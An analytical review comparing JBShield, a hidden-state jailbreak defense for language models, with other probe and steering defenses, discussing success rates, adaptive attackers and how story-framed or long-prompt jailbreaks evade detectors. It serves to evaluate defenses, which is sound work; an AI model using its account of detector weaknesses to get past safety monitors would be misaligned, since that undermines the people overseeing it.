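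The zero success rates are stronger evidence when the attacks are pooled. Across the nine attacks, only one of more than 400 attempts succeeded on each of Llama3-8B, Vicuna-13B and Llama2-7B, which puts each model's average success rate for this mix of attacks below about 1.5%.

Zhang and colleagues' public software includes the prompts from this test and a script that repeats the evaluation in about two hours. Rerunning the script checks the published numbers, but it cannot measure how much success rates vary between new batches of attacks, because it uses the same prompts each time.

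### What each edit contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether both edits are necessary by removing one at a time. Average attack success rose to 12% when they only subtracted the jailbreak direction and to 13% when they only added the toxic direction.

Changing the hidden states along the jailbreak direction makes most jailbreaks fail, even without also changing them along the toxic direction. This is causal evidence, which the word lists could not provide. Zhang and colleagues did not test a random vector of the same length, so their result alone does not rule out that any change of that size would stop a jailbreak. Ball and colleagues' test with random vectors makes that unlikely, so the direction itself probably matters.

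The averages hide large differences between models, as the following success rates show.

| Model | Both edits | Only subtracting jailbreak direction | Only adding toxic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 39% | 30% |
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.2% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.2% | 6% | 3% |

On the two Llama models, either edit alone achieves most of the reduction in jailbreak success. On Vicuna-13B, subtracting the jailbreak direction contributes much more than the other edit. On Mistral-7B, the defense requires both edits, most clearly against the Puzzler attack, which succeeded every time when only one edit was applied and never when both were.

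Against GCG, however, the full defense did worse than either edit alone, if the reported numbers are right. On Mistral-7B, GCG succeeded 36% of the time against both edits and 20% against either one alone. On Vicuna-7B, it succeeded 18% of the time against both, 4% with only the jailbreak direction subtracted, and 0% with only the toxic direction added.

Sampling noise could explain the Mistral-7B result. With 50 prompts on each side and equal true rates, a gap of 16 points or more would appear about one time in ten. Noise is a weaker explanation for Vicuna-7B, where a split of nine successes to none would appear less than once in 300 tries. These are the strangest gaps among 90 comparisons, which makes chance somewhat more plausible, but probably not enough to explain the Vicuna-7B result.

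Different test prompts could also explain the result. Zhang and colleagues generated new GCG prompts against the fully defended model, but they do not say whether they did the same for each edit alone. If they reused existing prompts, the single-edit versions faced an easier test. The two edits together may also sometimes push the hidden states outside the range in which the model behaves normally. Repeating the comparison several times, with new prompts for every version, would separate these explanations.

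Zhang and colleagues also tried detecting and strengthening only the toxic concept, using plain harmful prompts from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. None of the five models gave an unsafe answer. Only Mistral-7B had much room to improve, since without a defense it answered 30% of the AdvBench prompts and 10% of the HEx-PHI prompts unsafely. Self-Reminder, a simpler method that adds text telling the model to be responsible, did about as well, lowering Mistral-7B's rates to zero and 3%.

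### Utility and cost

A defense could stop jailbreaks by making the model useless, so Zhang and colleagues measured the model's performance on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They report that performance changed by less than 2%.

The MMLU result mostly measures false alarms, because steering runs only after detection and an exam question that the detector doesn't flag gets the same answer as it would without JBShield. MMLU is also an easy test of false alarms, since exam questions look nothing like the harmless role-play that the toxic test often flags as harmful on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. To measure how steering affects a legitimate user's answer, an evaluator would have to apply it to harmless prompts regardless of detection and grade the results.

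JBShield-M adds little running time and no tokens to the prompt, whereas Self-Reminder adds 47 tokens and In-Context Defense adds 57. On Mistral-7B, the average time for a jailbreak prompt was 0.0817 seconds with JBShield-M and 0.0810 seconds without it. For benign prompts, JBShield-M did not noticeably change the time, while SafeDecoding took about seven times as long as the undefended model.

These times are too short for writing a full answer, so they probably cover only processing the prompt. They may also leave out some of the work of steering. JBShield needs the scores from both layers before it can decide to steer, and by then the model has already passed the lower layer, so steering a flagged prompt should require rerunning at least part of the computation. That would still take little time compared with generating a few hundred tokens, and unflagged prompts would not need it.

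### Attackers who know the defense

An attacker who knows how a defense works can design an attack to evade it. Zhang and colleagues tested three such adaptive attacks, based on AutoDAN, GCG and LLM-Fuzzer (another automated jailbreak tool), with 50 prompts per model. The success rates were as follows.

| Model | AutoDAN-based | GCG-based | LLM-Fuzzer-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 14% | 2% |
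| Vicuna-7B | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama2-7B | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The full version of the JBShield paper reports average success rates of 0.4% for the AutoDAN-based attack, 4.0% for the GCG-based attack and 0.4% for the LLM-Fuzzer-based attack. The last two match the table, but the AutoDAN-based column averages 3.6%, and Vicuna-7B is the only model in it with a nonzero rate. The 0.4% is probably an error, and 3.6% is the figure to use.

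The GCG results cast doubt on how demanding these tests were. Ordinary GCG succeeded 36% of the time on the defended Mistral-7B and 18% on the defended Vicuna-7B, while the version designed with knowledge of JBShield succeeded 14% and 0% of the time. Knowing the defense should not make an attacker worse off, because the attacker can always use the ordinary attack instead. The low success rates may therefore reflect weak attacks more than a strong defense. Derya and Sunar (2026) found in *Revisiting JBShield* that an attacker with full knowledge of JBShield succeeded in up to 53% of attempts against detection and 31% against steering on Llama-3-8B.

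## How JBShield compares with other defenses that use internal states

JBShield is a form of representation engineering, a term that Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers look for directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to concepts, then use those directions to monitor or steer the model. JBShield-D monitors the model, and JBShield-M steers it.

All the defenses compared here need access to the model's internals. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can use them, but a customer who rents a closed model through an online interface can't. Filters that work on text, such as Llama Guard, don't need this access.

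### The toxic direction and the refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues linked refusal in language models to a single direction in the models' hidden states. *AlphaSteer* (2025) uses their definition of this direction, which is the average last-token hidden state of prompts that the model refuses minus the average for prompts that it answers. Adding this direction to the hidden states makes a model refuse.

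JBShield computes its toxic direction differently, but the result can be almost the same vector. Each row of the difference matrix $D$ is a harmful prompt's hidden state minus a benign prompt's. Let $m$ be the average of the $n$ rows. The random pairing has no effect on $m$, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the rows, which describes how they spread around $m$. For any unit vector $v$,

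$$\frac{1}{n}\|Dv\|^2 = (m\cdot v)^2 + v^\top \Sigma v.$$

JBShield chooses the $v$ that makes this sum largest. The first term favors the direction of $m$, and the second favors whichever direction the pairs vary along most, such as topic. Write $\lambda$ for the largest variance in any direction and $\theta$ for the angle between $v$ and $m$ (choosing the sign of $v$ so that the angle is at most 90 degrees). The direction of $m$ itself gives a sum of at least $\|m\|^2$, while $v$ gives at most $\|m\|^2\cos^2\theta + \lambda$. Since $v$ must do at least as well,

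$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{\lambda}{\|m\|^2}.$$

If $m$ is five times as long as the largest standard deviation, the angle between $v$ and $m$ is at most about 12 degrees, and their cosine similarity is at least 0.98. If the largest standard deviation is greater than the length of $m$, the bound is useless and $v$ may mostly reflect topic. An implementer can check this by computing the cosine similarity between $v$ and $m$, and should probably use $m$ if it is low.

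The vector $m$ is the refusal direction if the model refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the benign ones. Mistral-7B complies with some plain harmful requests, so on that model $m$ could differ somewhat from the refusal direction. Zhang and colleagues argue that the toxic concept explains why harmful and benign prompts differ inside a model, and that earlier work on the refusal direction didn't. But their explanation is an interpretation of nearly the same vector, and the singular value decomposition adds no evidence for it.

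JBShield differs from the other defenses by adding a jailbreak direction and by flagging a prompt as a jailbreak only if it activates both that direction and the toxic one. The requirement that both be active is probably the more original part, because Ball and colleagues had already computed and subtracted vectors much like the jailbreak direction.

### Other ways to act on hidden states

The closest relative of JBShield is conditional activation steering, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, developed at IBM Research and the University of Pennsylvania. It also uses two vectors. A condition vector $c$ determines whether to intervene, and a behavior vector $v$ makes the model refuse:

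$$h \leftarrow h + f\,\alpha\,v.$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state and $\alpha$ is a strength the operator sets by hand. The switch $f$ is 1 or 0 depending on how closely $h$ aligns with $c$. A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and whether the switch turns on above or below that threshold.

The behavior vector has a better basis than JBShield's toxic direction because it captures refusal itself, while JBShield relies on the contrast between harmful and benign prompts to produce refusals. Lee and colleagues derived the vector by combining 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer, then contrasting the two kinds of opening. They built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and the same number of Alpaca instructions.

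On Hermes 2 Pro, the method raised refusals of harmful requests from 19% to 83%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. Adding the behavior vector without the condition raised refusals of both. Operators can also combine condition vectors into rules, such as refusing hate speech or legal questions, or refusing everything except health questions. This flexibility is the best reason to choose the method over JBShield. But the main tests use plain harmful requests, so they don't show how well it stops jailbreaks. An attack that weakens the harm signal could keep the condition from triggering, and could also defeat JBShield's toxic test.

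*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a sparse part of the hidden state for every prompt, without first detecting whether the prompt is a jailbreak. The operator can change the balance between safety and usefulness while the model runs. Attackers have no detector to evade, which is an advantage given how JBShield-D fared against informed attackers. The drawback is that harmless prompts get the adjustment too.

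Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, retrain the model to redirect hidden states that would lead to a harmful answer and try to leave the others unchanged. They don't need a separate detector or a direction calibrated for each attack, but the operator has to fine-tune the model and check that it still performs well. JBShield doesn't change the model's weights, and recalibrating it for a new attack takes only 30 examples of that attack.

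### FrameShield's tests of JBShield

The PAIR attack often hides a harmful request in a plausible story, and these fluent prompts are among the hardest for JBShield to detect. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built FrameShield to detect such prompts and compared it with JBShield. They distinguish a prompt's goal (what the user wants) from its framing (how the user presents it).

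FrameShield uses a small network to split a model's hidden state into a goal vector and a framing vector. The network was trained on GoalFrameBench, a collection of 6,269 prompts that GPT-4.1 wrote by keeping a goal and changing the framing, or keeping a framing and changing the goal. FrameShield then measures how the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts vary, and flags a prompt whose framing vector falls outside that range. The threshold should let through about 95% of benign prompts.

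The table gives accuracy and F1 on GoalFrameBench. One version of FrameShield uses the model's last layer, and the other uses the layer that best separates benign from harmful prompts in a calibration set.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
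| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.87 |

On GoalFrameBench, JBShield averages 0.67 accuracy and 0.70 F1, far below the results in its own paper. FrameShield with a selected layer averages 0.81 accuracy and 0.78 F1. One likely reason for JBShield's low scores is that the benchmark puts harmless goals into the same kinds of story as harmful ones, such as a film consultant asking how to protect creative work from piracy. JBShield's toxic test also performed poorly on harmless role-play with two models.

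The comparison gives FrameShield an advantage, because Farzam and colleagues trained it on the same collection that supplied the test prompts. FrameShield also doesn't fully separate a prompt's goal from its framing. On Llama3-8B, the framing explains 22% of the variance in the framing vector and the goal explains 18%, so FrameShield may partly be detecting harmful goals.

JBShield does better on the original PAIR prompts from which Farzam and colleagues built the harmful part of the collection. The last-layer FrameShield has higher reported accuracy on six of eight models, but JBShield has higher F1 on six. On Mistral-7B, FrameShield has a reported accuracy of 0.92 and F1 of 0.64, while JBShield has 0.88 for both. These can't all be true accuracies and F1 scores on the same prompts, because FrameShield's scores imply that jailbreaks make up at most about 16% of the test set, while JBShield's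 imply at least 40%.

The numbers are consistent if "accuracy" means recall, as it seems to in most of the JBShield paper. On that reading, FrameShield caught 92% of the jailbreaks and JBShield 88%, but about half of FrameShield's flags were false alarms, compared with 12% of JBShield's. Most operators would prefer JBShield's result. On Qwen2-0.5B, the selected-layer FrameShield did clearly better, with an "accuracy" of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.94, against JBShield's 0.83 and 0.85. On Qwen2.5-7B, both methods had an "accuracy" of 0.83, but FrameShield's F1 was 0.64 and JBShield's was 0.85.

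Farzam and colleagues also tested FrameShield on categories of goal that they had left out of its benign reference set. The last-layer version's average accuracy barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72. The selected-layer version's average fell from 0.81 to 0.74, with a drop from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen2.5-7B. They did not run this test on JBShield, so the results don't show which method works better on new goals.

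FrameShield also takes more computation to set up. Training the network for one layer of Llama3-8B takes about four hours on an H100, a data-center graphics card, while calibrating JBShield mostly means running 90 prompts through the model.

### Harm or phrasing?

A detector can separate two datasets without detecting harm, because the datasets also differ in style. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. Most of the probes used the last token's hidden state at the last layer.

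Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but the probes failed on harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B learned to separate Alpaca instructions from the ForbiddenQuestions dataset with 99.4% accuracy, but recognized only 0.4% of AdvBench requests as harmful. Most other combinations did better, though no probe trained on a different dataset recognized more than 47% of AdvBench requests.

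Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the grammar, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained on AdvBench and Alpaca still labeled 79% of these harmless AdvBench-style prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probe labeled 96% correctly. Vocabulary mattered too. On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the false positive rate was 40% to 80%.

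The models did have information about harm. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of them answered correctly at least 96% of the time. The probes had instead learned an easier distinction that worked just as well on their training data.

JBShield could have the same problem. Its benign prompts come from Alpaca, and most of its harmful ones come from AdvBench. If AdvBench requests share a style that Alpaca instructions lack, that style is part of the average difference $m$, and so of the toxic direction. Using a single direction instead of a trained classifier doesn't remove the style. For eight of the nine attacks, the jailbreak prompts use requests from the collections that supplied the calibration prompts, so the main detection tests would not reveal the problem.

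This is still indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues did not test JBShield, and they used plain requests, whereas JBShield detects jailbreaks. They also report accuracy at a fixed threshold. A probe could rank new harmful prompts above benign ones and still miss them all because the threshold is too high. A few new calibration prompts might fix that. JBShield's low false positive rate on OR-Bench is somewhat reassuring, although its jailbreak test may be why the rate is low. To test this directly, one could calibrate JBShield as usual and then run only its toxic test on harmful requests from HarmBench and on the harmless bread-style prompts.

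### Probes in deployed models

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published results on probes for their own commercial models. Both systems use a probe that takes little compute as a first check, then pass some cases to a classifier that takes more. Unlike JBShield, neither system steers the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a defense for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The defense uses a probe, a linear classifier that takes the hidden states from every layer and scores each token, including while Claude is writing its answer. The probe smooths its scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger it. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores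 the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. They also paid people to attack it. In roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one method that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and no method that answered all eight. This is a much harder test than JBShield's adaptive attacks, which each used 50 prompts per model, but it covers a narrower range of harm.

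They also found that probes did worse with fewer layers, which is a reason to doubt JBShield's choice of one layer per concept. The probe and the external classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. An operator could likewise try combining JBShield with a text classifier such as Llama Guard.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They used 3,175 training prompts, about 35 times as many as JBShield uses for one attack. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

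| Method | Hidden states used | Data | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Last prompt token, one layer per concept | 90 prompts per attack | Steers the answer |
| Conditional activation steering | Selected layer | 8,100 prompts for the condition vector | Adds a refusal vector |
| FrameShield | Last or selected layer | 6,269 prompts, arranged in pairs | Detection only |
| Anthropic's probe | Every token of the exchange, all layers | Synthetic exchanges | Second classifier |
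| Google DeepMind's probe | Every prompt token, middle layer | 3,175 prompts | Language model checks uncertain cases |

None of these methods changes the weights of the model it protects.

Kramár and colleagues found the same weakness in simple probes as Wang and colleagues did. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks, 70% of jailbreaks and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The probe they selected computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of the attacks in very long prompts and 2% of the jailbreaks, though its training data included neither very long prompts nor these jailbreaks.

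Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. The Gemini results are evidence against such a strong claim, because a better probe design generalized to several new kinds of prompt. These results also suggest that a detector doesn't need 30 examples of each jailbreak if it learns from its training data to recognize the underlying harmful request.

But the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as natural-sounding stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.
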